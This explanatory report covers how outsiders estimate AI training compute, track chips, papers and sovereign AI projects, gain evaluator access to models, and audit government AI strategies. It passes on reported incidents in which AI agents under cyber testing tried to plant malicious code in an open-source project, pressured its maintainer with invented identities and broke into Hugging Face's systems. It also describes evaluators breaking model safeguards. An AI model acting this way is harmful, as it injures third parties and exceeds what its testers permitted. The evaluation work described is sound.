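The South Korean model A.X K1 allows a comparison of the two routes. A consortium led by the telecoms company SK Telecom trained it with some government funding. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, a database of government-backed projects kept by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists nearly all the numbers needed. A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion for each token, and it trained on about 10 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 2 × 10^24 operations.

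The hardware method uses the entry's figures of 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips running for about 73 days. An H200 can do about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice as many in the less precise 8-bit arithmetic, which SK Telecom used. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, the total is 2.6 to 3.8 × 10^24 operations using the 16-bit peak, or 5.1 to 7.7 × 10^24 using the 8-bit peak. The highest of these figures is nearly four times the first answer. The first answer is probably closer, since it doesn't need a guess about utilisation. If it is right, the chips ran at only 10% to 16% of their 8-bit peak.

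Putting all 519 billion parameters into the first formula, instead of the 33 billion in use, would be a much larger error. It would give 3.1 × 10^25, almost sixteen times too high.

For closed models, estimators often have neither set of numbers and work backwards from a model's price, its speed, or an executive's remark about what it cost. Epoch AI therefore grades the figures in its database by how certain it is of them. It is 90% sure that a figure marked "confident" is within a factor of three of the true value, a "likely" figure within a factor of ten, and a "speculative" one within a factor of thirty. Training compute has grown by a factor of billions since the early days of machine learning, so a threefold error hardly shows on a chart of that history. It matters much more when someone wants to know whether a particular model is above or below a threshold.

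### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates of the computing power behind its Claude models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that public estimates had typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026). He said most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations.

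*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, made the same point on social media and added that many of the models used far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum post by backslashN, cites a clarification from McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the initial training on text. So Anthropic did not get under 10^26 by leaving out later stages of training.

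In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov, who publishes his own estimates of model sizes, revised his figure for the Claude Opus 4 models. He had guessed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter, or 78 trillion tokens in total, for which the first formula gives 3 × 10^26. He now guesses 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives 7.3 × 10^25, about a quarter as much. The parameter guess enters the formula twice, because it also determines the number of tokens.

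Nesov had inferred the size of the models partly from what Anthropic earns by running them, which depends on how efficiently its chips work. He had assumed utilisation of 60% to 70% and now thinks 40% is more likely. He also suspects that Anthropic trained in 16-bit arithmetic rather than the 8-bit he had assumed. Uncertainty about the number format also complicates the estimate for A.X K1. His new numbers are still guesses, adjusted to fit one new fact, but they show how errors of a factor of two or less in several reasonable assumptions can multiply into a fourfold error.

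An error of that size is outside Epoch's range for a "confident" estimate but well inside its range for a "likely" one. The direction of the errors should worry estimators more than their size. Random errors would mostly cancel out, leaving the average about right. Kaplan's statement implies that the errors were mostly in the same direction, perhaps because outsiders assumed that a better model must have taken more compute.

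Anthropic gave no figures for individual models, so outsiders cannot work out how large the errors were. "Most" also allows for exceptions, and Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with the largest models, Fable and Mythos, having used more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic also has views on how governments should use this information. 机器之心 notes that the company has been asking since June 2026 for a lower legal threshold of 10^25. That would bring more of its own models under regulation, so it is hard to see the disclosure as an attempt to escape the rules, though a low figure does make its engineers look efficient.

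### Laws that count operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, compares the three states' rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

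A developer has to use its own figure, not an outside estimate, to determine whether one of these laws covers its model. Outside estimates matter earlier, when legislators set the threshold, and later, if anyone suspects a developer of ignoring the law.

Public estimates available when SB 53 passed in 2025 implied that a training threshold of 10^26 operations would cover most of the leading models by the end of 2026, but it missed most of Anthropic's. The company probably remains covered, since the law applies to any developer that has trained at least one model above the threshold. But some duties, such as publishing a report when a model is released, apply only to the models above it. A model just below the threshold can therefore face fewer requirements than a weaker one just above it.

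California also made this sort of mistake hard to correct. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed the bill by excluding models below the compute threshold and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust definitions by regulation, so changing the threshold now takes a new law. The findings at the start of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledge that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be needed. The EU has more flexibility because the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the 10^25 threshold.

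Estimates are also poor evidence against a developer. Suppose an outside group estimates that an unreported model took 2 × 10^26 operations, and believes the figure is accurate to within a factor of three. The true number could be anywhere from 0.7 to 6 × 10^26, so the estimate doesn't prove that the developer crossed the 10^26 threshold. The group would need an estimate above 3 × 10^26 to be reasonably sure. Such an estimate might justify a regulator's request for the developer's records, but not a fine.

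Regulators also want to know how many models they will have to oversee. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a paper from the University of Edinburgh and GovAI, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected how much compute the industry would use for training and divided it between larger and smaller runs. They expected 103 to 306 models trained with more than 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 with more than 10^26, both with 90% confidence. The number of new models would rise each year. They also tried a moving threshold, which covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. This threshold captured a steady 14 to 16 models a year, few enough for a small regulator to handle.

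Epoch AI similarly forecast about ten notable models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Its intervals reflect uncertainty about the price of computing, the length of training runs and how developers divide compute among models. Epoch warned that its projections would probably undercount models once a threshold is far below the frontier, because small models are less likely to be documented or to count as notable.

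Kaplan's disclosure suggests an error in the other direction, since a forecast based on inflated estimates will predict that models cross each threshold too early. Epoch estimates that training compute for leading models grows four to five times a year. At that rate, estimates three times too high would make every predicted crossing eight or nine months too early, which is tolerable in a forecast to 2028. A change in how developers use compute would be a bigger problem. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier indefinitely without any single run above 10^26, because better algorithms now account for most of the gains. If so, the number of models above 10^26 could stop indicating how many models are dangerous.

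*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper with a GovAI corresponding author, had recommended using thresholds only to select models for a closer look. Evaluations and risk assessments would then determine what the developer had to do. The paper also recommended that regulators update the thresholds and combine them with other measures. The disclosure strengthens the case for that advice. Compute is still attractive as a first filter because a developer can calculate it before training begins, when there is no model to benchmark yet.

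Lowering the threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic wants, would add more of the models that now fall below it to the list. By Kumar and Manning's figures, the list would be roughly twice as long by the end of 2028. California may rely less on any threshold in future. In November 2026, the Governor published recommendations, in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), that would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies.

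The consequences could be worse for proposed international agreements to control AI by monitoring large chip clusters. backslashN worried that if frontier models need so little compute, a cluster too small for inspectors to notice might soon be enough to train one. Nesov answered that it depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. He guessed that reproducing the mid-2026 model Fable 5 with the best current methods would still take about 10^26 operations.

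### Counting chips instead of training runs

A single training run now uses only a small share of a leading developer's computing power. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing and related infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and 40% utilisation. At an assumed $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million, or 1.4% of Anthropic's spending for the quarter; at $5 an hour, it would be 3.5%. The rest goes on serving customers, running experiments, producing artificial training data and much else. These figures fit with Kaplan's view that compute is perhaps the most important resource for AI research, but the size of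 a company's largest run is no longer a good guide to how much compute it has.

Trackers have therefore started to count chips and data centres as well. They compare different chips in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same amount of computing. In an example from November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter. That was about 65% more than in the previous quarter, but their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the newer chips were faster. Epoch also estimates the capacity of individual sites, and puts a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that it ranks as the world's largest.

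Totals like these are harder to hide than a training run, because chipmakers report sales to investors and large data centres are visible in satellite images. But they do not show who is using the chips or for what. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest is spread across many other companies, and most of it may never be used to train anything like a frontier model.

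The missing information is in the companies' own accounts. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers publish how they divide their compute between uses, and gave a first set of figures for Anthropic. If other developers do the same, outsiders will have more published figures to check and will rely less on their own estimates.

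### Research papers and patents

Since 2022, CSET has run the largest public effort to track AI research papers through its Emerging Technology Observatory, a set of free databases and online tools. Most of them draw on a collection of more than 200 million records of scholarly articles.

CSET takes its publication records from several commercial and open indexes, such as Web of Science and OpenAlex. The same paper often appears in more than one index, so software merges records that share a title, abstract, reference list or digital identifier and match on at least one more detail, such as the year or author surnames. If this step fails, a preprint and its journal version count as two papers.

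Deciding which papers are about AI is harder. A keyword search would miss new methods and pick up papers that mention AI only in passing. CSET's researchers trained a language model on papers from the preprint server arXiv, where authors file their work under subjects such as machine learning or computer vision. The model then classifies all the other papers by their titles and abstracts. The definition of "AI research" in the data therefore roughly follows how computer scientists categorize their own preprints. A hospital study that uses an AI tool to read scans might or might not be counted.

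The Observatory assigns papers to countries by the addresses of the authors' institutions. A paper written jointly in Beijing and Boston counts once for China and once for the United States, so countries' shares can add up to more than 100%. A paper by a Chinese citizen working in Boston counts for the United States. To count a company's papers, the Observatory has to link the company to its subsidiaries and to all the names its employees publish under.

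Users see the results through separate tools. The Country Activity Tracker compares countries' AI papers, patents and private investment. PARAT makes similar comparisons for several hundred companies and uses online career profiles to estimate how many AI workers each employs. The Map of Science groups papers that cite one another, so a user can find a fast-growing line of research that has no name yet. AGORA collects AI laws and policies, including SB 53.

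In March 2025 the Observatory used the paper data to compare research on the design and manufacture of computer chips. It found about 475,000 papers from 2018 to 2023, counting only those with an abstract in English.

| Location of authors' institutions | Share of all papers | Share of the most-cited 10% |
|---|---|---|
| China | 34% | 50% |
| Europe | 18% | 17% |
| United States | 15% | 22% |

China published more than twice as many papers as the United States, and its lead was about as large among the most-cited papers. This suggests that Chinese institutions were not just producing many weak papers. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, because researchers tend to cite colleagues in their own country and China has the most researchers in the field.

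Counting only papers with English abstracts probably understates China's share. Many Chinese journals publish only in Chinese, and most of them are in CNKI, a database CSET used in earlier work. In 2023 CNKI began cutting off foreign users from parts of its collection. The gap may be small for basic AI research, where ambitious Chinese scientists publish in English, and larger for applied and military work. CSET's translators fill some of the gap by hand.

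Unpublished company research distorts the figures the other way, because in a database of papers, a company that has stopped publishing can't easily be told apart from one that has stopped doing research. Leading chip firms such as Nvidia and Taiwan's TSMC keep their most valuable methods secret, and China's large share of papers has not given it an equal share of the chip market. Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS database. Similarly, OpenAI published detailed papers on its early AI models but not on GPT-4.

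A country's AI patent count reflects how its companies and officials treat patents more than how good its AI is. Companies file patents to protect work they intend to sell, but patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after filing, which is a long time in AI. A patent also discloses the invention, so a developer with a better way to train models may prefer to keep it secret. Chinese counts are even harder to interpret because, for years, local governments paid people to file, and many of the resulting patents had little commercial value.

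### CNAS's database of government projects

Governments have also begun building their own AI infrastructure and models, usually to avoid depending on American or Chinese companies. This is usually called sovereign AI. Pablo Chavez, Vivek Chilukuri and Ruby Scanlon of CNAS launched the Sovereign AI Index in April 2026 to track these projects. It lists each project's purpose, budget, location, technical details, partners and status, but despite its name it doesn't rank countries.

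The method document for CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) sets three tests for including a project. The government must support it materially, which requires both a document, such as a contract or a law, and a contribution, such as money, land or computing time. The project must have an explicit national purpose, which can be security, the economy or the preservation of language and culture. It must also involve substantial public investment in computing infrastructure, a model or data. When the budget is publicly known, that means at least $2 million for infrastructure and $250,000 for models and datasets. CNAS set these minimums low to avoid excluding projects because their country is poor.

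Many governments publish no budgets for individual projects. In those cases the researchers look for documents showing how public money or resources reach the project, and for signs of its scale, such as the number of chips. CNAS admits that this applies different standards of evidence to open and secretive governments, but reasonably argues that results under a uniform rule would mostly reflect which governments publish their accounts. The researchers also grade each project on the certainty of its sources and on how clearly it meets the tests, but they don't publish the grades, so readers can't tell a solid entry from a borderline one.

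Other rules exclude anything announced before December 2022, the month after ChatGPT came out, unless it has had new AI investment since. Ordinary purchases of commercial AI services don't count, and neither do press releases about a "strategic partnership" that lacks substance. Computing infrastructure must be in the country or its region.

The CNAS index leaves out the United States and China because CNAS wanted to track other countries. CNAS cites an estimate that the two have 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, so the index covers what governments are doing about the remaining 10%. Because it has no comparable figures for the two leaders, it cannot show whether other countries are catching up.

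The index had 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions at its launch, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* in Chavez's newsletter, Consensus Drift. By August it had 184 in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). Only 41 of the projects date from the first half of 2026, and the April edition must already have included some of those, so at least four of the 45 additions are older projects that the researchers found later. Some of the apparent growth therefore comes from better searching, and later editions will probably add more projects from the most recent months.

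The index gives each project one of four statuses: announced, in procurement, in development or operational. A project counts as announced once the government has made a documented commitment, even if it has not yet looked for a supplier. It counts as operational once its services are at least partly available, so a data centre could qualify with only a tenth of its planned capacity running.

CNAS's investment totals combine plans, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent, because the underlying documents often don't distinguish between them. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment, and the top ten countries for about 90%, so a single doubtful entry can change the totals considerably.

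The budget in one of the largest entries looks doubtful. The index lists the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud as operational, with a budget of $3.54 billion and "more than 4,000" Nvidia Blackwell chips. If the number is close to 4,000, that is almost $900,000 a chip, many times what such a chip costs. The budget equals 13 billion dirhams, the amount Abu Dhabi announced for its entire government digital strategy for 2025 to 2027, so the index probably lists the money for a whole programme as the budget of one project. The entry for a computing centre at the University of Cape Town keeps the two separate. It records a grant of about $4.2 million and notes that the wider partnership, worth $78 million, is not the project's budget.

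Counting projects is safer than adding up the money spent on them, though it gives a national supercomputer and a small language dataset the same weight. Forty percent of the countries in the index have only one project. CNAS names India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan among the "handful" of places with operational programmes in all three areas: computing, models and data.

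## What access outsiders have to models and company records

Outside groups can count chips and research papers without permission, but they need the developer's help to test a model before its release, switch off its safeguards or read its training records. Third-party access is the permission, tools and information that a developer gives to outside evaluators, and companies differ greatly in how much they give.

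### Levels of access

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) sorts access into three levels, using a scale by Jacob Charnock and colleagues. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert wrote the paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after workshops with developers, evaluators and security specialists. Google, which decides how much access evaluators get to its own models, supported the project.

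With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts to the model and reads the answers, much as a customer does. That is enough to run most benchmarks and to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. It gives little insight into why the model answered as it did.

Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings. The evaluator might see the probability the model gave to each possible next word, or read its raw chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem. Suppose two models both get a question wrong, but one gave the right answer a probability of 45% and the other 1%. The first is probably much closer to answering such questions correctly, but an evaluator who saw only the answers couldn't tell. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, or training the model further on new examples, which sometimes brings out an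 ability that ordinary prompts miss.

White-box access covers the model's weights (parameters), the calculations inside it, its training data and the developer's internal documents. Epoch AI could check only indirectly for leaked FrontierMath problems, but an evaluator with access to the training data could search it for them.

Access to a version of the model without safeguards is hard to place on this scale, because an evaluator can use that version through an ordinary black-box interface. Tests of dangerous abilities need such versions because a model that refuses a request may still be able to do what was asked. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run cyber tests with the developers' screening software turned off, to measure the most a model could do. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* points out that results obtained this way are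 harder to apply to normal customer use. An evaluator also has to test the released version to find out how well the safeguards work.

| Access | Question it helps answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface (black-box) | Can a customer get the model to do this? | Whether a refusal hides an ability |
| Version without safeguards | What could the model do if its safeguards failed? | How easily a user could get past them |
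| Probabilities, raw reasoning, fine-tuning (grey-box) | Did ordinary prompts miss an ability? | What was in the training data |
| Weights and training data (white-box) | What inside the model produces this behaviour? Had it seen the test? | How the company uses the model |
| Internal records | Did the developer follow its own safety policy? | Anything nobody wrote down |

Hurel and colleagues think white-box access probably gives the most accurate picture of a model's risks. But evaluators need the staff and methods to use it, and researchers do not yet understand well how these models work internally.

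Readers of an evaluation also need to know what access the evaluators had. *Audit Cards* (2025), a review of existing evaluation reports, found that most left out the level and type of access, along with the evaluators' backgrounds and conflicts of interest. If a report finds no dangerous ability and does not mention access, readers cannot tell whether the evaluators searched thoroughly or had only the access a customer would have.

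### Security risks and safeguards

Hurel and colleagues name seven security risks of giving outsiders access. Someone could steal the model, tamper with it, find ways around its safety controls, or learn enough about its training to build a similar one. Staff could expose secrets by accident. Attackers could steal an evaluator's login details, or exploit an account that stays open after the work ends.

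The paper rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk. "High" means that an attack would be significantly harder without that access. These are some of the ratings:

| Type of access | Theft | Tampering | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Medium | – | High | Low |
| Reading the model's internals | High | – | Medium | High |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |
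| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High |

Even query-only access carries a medium risk of theft, because a rival can train a copy on the model's answers, a technique called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this through OpenAI's ordinary interface. Keeping evaluators out would not prevent distillation, since any customer can try it.

The paper describes its ratings as indicative and bases them on research, public incidents and expert opinion. The ratings do not estimate how often evaluators cause a breach, and most of the paper's real cases involve people other than evaluators. In one, prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing information about the company's data centres. In another, hackers stole access tokens from a company that supplied a chatbot. In the closest case, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved researchers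 in February 2023, and the whole model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak is good evidence against sending out copies of the weights, but weaker evidence against letting evaluators examine them on the developer's premises.

The proposed safeguards would mostly keep the model where it is. Evaluators would work in a secure environment where they could not export anything and would see only what their test requires. Their logins would expire automatically, and the developer would vet their staff and log their sessions. Contracts would require them to destroy data afterwards and report any breach.

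Some of these measures put the evaluator at a disadvantage. A developer that logs every session can read the questions in an evaluator's private benchmark. The paper also suggests that contracts require evaluators to tell the developer about dangerous abilities within a set number of hours. Quick notice makes sense for an urgent flaw, but it also gives the company time to prepare its response before others learn of the problem. To balance this, the paper proposes legal protection for researchers who act in good faith.

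As of May 2026, no international standard existed for outside access to AI models and company records. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including unprotected versions of a model where appropriate. The code does not define "sufficient", so developers and evaluators still have to negotiate what it means.

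### Voluntary access in Britain

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) described how negotiations over access went in the field's early years. Between January and April 2024, its researchers interviewed 16 experts from AI developers, evaluation companies, universities and civil society. They found that testing was voluntary, that companies could choose which tests to run, and that evaluators without an existing relationship with a company had trouble getting access. Interviewees also said that test results did not always change what a company did or whether it released a model.

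Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these problems were. The researchers did not treat better access as a complete solution. They thought evaluations worked best for exploring risks, less well for investigating a particular company, and least well as a condition for putting a model on sale. They still wanted regulators to have new powers, possibly including one to block a release. A regulator with that power would sometimes have to act on tests that the institute considered insufficient to establish safety.

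The institute returned to the subject in July 2026, when AISI was well established. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises its new report. The institute praised AISI's technical ability but said that it still relied on companies' cooperation and had no link to any regulator that could act on its findings. It called for a dedicated regulator with powers to compel access for testing, set conditions for release and intervene when a model causes harm.

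This weakness became apparent within three months. In late September, Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that access returned after 17 days, but concludes that AISI can no longer take early access for granted.

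A British law might not have prevented the interruption, because OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced a demand from Britain and a contrary request from their own government. Britain could have kept an untested model off its market, but then British customers could not have used it, and the developer could still have released it everywhere else.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that in October the British government proposed a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of a legal power to obtain models among ten gaps in Britain's rules, along with the lack of independent checks on what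 companies say about safety. The committee also noted that American and Chinese firms build most of the leading models, outside the reach of British law.

### The case against compulsion

Many people who value AISI's work do not want it to have legal powers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argues that AISI should be an independent technical body, not a regulator. Voluntary testing has practical benefits. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Xander Davies, who leads an AISI testing team, describes breaking the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. His team shares such findings with the companies, which try to fix the problem and report back. A company that expected a fine for each flaw might hand over only what the law required, and its engineers might stop answering informal questions.

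The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposal for a separate regulator partly meets this objection, since AISI could keep testing models while another body made demands of companies. Companies would still worry about AISI passing its findings to the regulator. But if AISI never shared them, the regulator would have to repeat its work or make decisions without it. The usefulness of the split depends on the rules for sharing findings, which could, for example, let AISI report minor flaws only to the developer but require it to report severe ones to the regulator.

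Security is a more immediate concern, because testing can do harm. In early August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had misbehaved during a routine cyber test. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. If more organisations test powerful models with their safeguards off, more of them will have to contain accidents like this.

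But developers have had similar accidents. OpenAI disclosed in July that, during a cyber evaluation, its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In August, Meta reported that a model had exploited a flaw in an outside service while a security firm was testing it. These cases support strict rules for everyone who runs such tests, inside or outside the company. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security of its own evaluations and said that work remained.

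Trade secrets are harder to protect by technical means. An evaluator who learns how a developer trained its model will still know it on the next job, which may be for a competitor. Contracts can forbid using that knowledge, but breaches would be hard to detect. This is a good reason to limit access to training methods. It is a much weaker reason to withhold a version of the model without safeguards, because that version reveals little about how the developer built it.

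Compelling access would also cost money. *Under the radar?* found that evaluations already took a lot of time and labour. Developers would have to build secure environments and assign engineers to support the visitors, and the regulator would have to hire people who could earn more at the companies they inspect. The cost would be much harder for a small developer to bear than for Google. A law could limit this burden by applying only to the most capable models, although a threshold based on training compute would miss some of them.

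Certification is a possible alternative. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for evaluators, especially those working on critical national infrastructure, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify the firms that meet them. In July 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute examined how market incentives could professionalise AI assurance. It concluded that organisations would first have to agree on shared definitions and practices, according to Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance*. Certification could reassure developers that are worried about leaks, but it would not help with those that don't want scrutiny.

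### What companies and governments keep back

Outsiders know least about models that a company has not released. A developer may use a new model for its own research and programming for months before customers see it, and some models never go on sale. Outsiders cannot benchmark a model during this period unless the developer agrees to early testing. The Commons committee listed weak controls on such internal use as another of the ten gaps it identified.

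Evaluators who get access cannot always publish freely. METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 is unusually open about its terms, which readers would not otherwise know. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report because the company had shared sensitive information. METR said it had not accepted that condition for any of its other published reports. In return, it could read the model's reasoning and received answers about how OpenAI had developed the model. This access made the report more informative, but the approval requirement that came with it made the report less independent.

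State testers publish selectively too. AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* says the institute cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material. It adds that the tests are not safety certificates and that the institute never endorses a model as safe. A company can truthfully advertise that AISI tested its model even if the public has no way to learn what the tests found.

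The United States has been more secretive about its process. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Ten days later, the government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to its newest models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that officials cited national security amid a disagreement over a possible jailbreak. It also reports that Anthropic suspended access for all customers because it could not easily comply any other way. Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026) reports that access resumed on 1 July.

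In early November, The Information reported in "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework" that officials would not disclose details of the framework. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a test of weapons knowledge could help a developer coach its model for the test and could also help a terrorist. The government could keep the questions secret and still publish which risks it tests for, how long reviews take and what happens when a model fails. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat competing companies alike.

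Evaluators also depend on employees who know what to ask for and can explain what they find. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks". OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

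The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true, since someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share more than the rules allow. An outsider would need the messages and the policy in force at the time to judge the case. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. A written agreement on what staff may share would protect them better than an informal understanding and make real breaches easier to identify.

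### Rating developers from public documents

Outsiders without special access can still compare what companies choose to publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a Stanford-led team started in 2023, scores developers on 100 indicators covering how a company built its main model, what the model is like and how people use it. A company gets one point for each indicator on which it discloses enough detail.

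| Edition | Developers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | about 40 |

For the 2024 edition, the team asked developers to submit reports, and many included facts they had never published, so the index itself led to some new disclosure. The later fall in scores is harder to interpret because part of it comes from revised indicators and the addition of companies such as xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. In the 2025 edition, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute and the effects of their models after release.

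The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, grades AI companies' safety practices. Its staff collect evidence from public documents and a questionnaire to companies, and a panel of independent experts awards the grades. The December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index covered eight companies and six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−. No company got above a D for its plans to control AI far more capable than people.

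The two indexes can rate the same company differently without either being wrong. A developer that publishes an alarming account of its safety testing earns transparency points, but a safety panel might lower its safety grade. A careful developer that publishes nothing would score badly on both. The safety grades also depend on which risks the panel thinks matter most, so a different panel could rank the companies differently on the same evidence.

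Neither team can routinely check whether a company does what its documents describe. A developer can earn credit for a policy of testing every model before release, and if staff skip a test, outsiders won't learn of it from the index unless someone leaks it or the company admits it. Low scores are more reliable evidence, at least of secrecy, because anyone can confirm that a document is missing.

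Even what companies publish often lacks detail. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, a study of 186 release reports from developers and 248 outside evaluations, found that developers' reporting on matters such as bias, privacy and the environment was sparse and often superficial. In some areas, including environmental impact, it was declining. An index could require more detail for each point, but companies would then score lower even if their practices had not changed, and the new scores would not be comparable with the old ones.

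## Checking a national strategy line by line

Governments usually publish more about their AI policies than companies do about their models, so outsiders can check a national AI strategy without permission. The standard tool is a line-item tracker, a table that lists each commitment in the strategy with its status and the evidence for that status. Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) developed the method in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* to check whether American agencies were carrying out AI laws already in force. Stanford researchers then used it to follow an executive order from President Biden. In 2026 the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, published a similar audit of President Trump's AI plan.

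### How a line-item tracker works

Researchers begin by splitting the text into commitments. In a law or an executive order, the word "shall" marks most of them, as in an agency shall publish a report, shall review its rules, or shall consider AI in its budget. Researchers list each commitment in its own row of a table, with the responsible body, any bodies that must help, and any deadline.

Lawrence and colleagues also recorded the kind of commitment in each row. Some commitments required a result by a certain date, and others required a result but had no deadline. The rest were continuing duties, such as providing expert advice, which an agency might perform for years without producing a document.

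The researchers then decide what will count as evidence, ideally before they start looking. For Stanford's later tracker, the team wanted an official document, an agency announcement or a press report to confirm a White House fact sheet's claim that a task was complete. This standard is modest because it lets one part of the government confirm the claims of another.

The next step is to search for the documents. For two requirements that applied to many agencies, Lawrence and colleagues searched the same four places for each agency: the web address where the document was supposed to be, Google, the agency's own search box, and the library on AI.gov, the government's AI website. They wanted to imitate what an ordinary member of the public might try. Anyone can repeat the search, and if it finds nothing, the document is at least hard to find.

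Finally, the researchers give each row a status and put a cutoff date on the whole table. Work that an agency finishes later doesn't count until the next update. This is a shortened row from Stanford HAI's tracker of Biden's order:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Section | 4.2(a)(i) |
| Task | Require developers of the most powerful models to report on their training, security and safety tests |
| Responsible body | Secretary of Commerce |
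| Deadline | 90 days (28 January 2024) |
| Status according to the White House | Implemented |
| Status according to the Commerce Department | Implemented / in progress |
| Status outsiders can verify | In progress |

The Commerce Secretary had announced that her department was using the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry, to demand the reports. But the department had not said which companies had to comply, and it would have to keep collecting and assessing reports to fulfil the task. With the three statuses side by side, readers can see where the government and the outside researchers disagree and check who is right.

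### The first results

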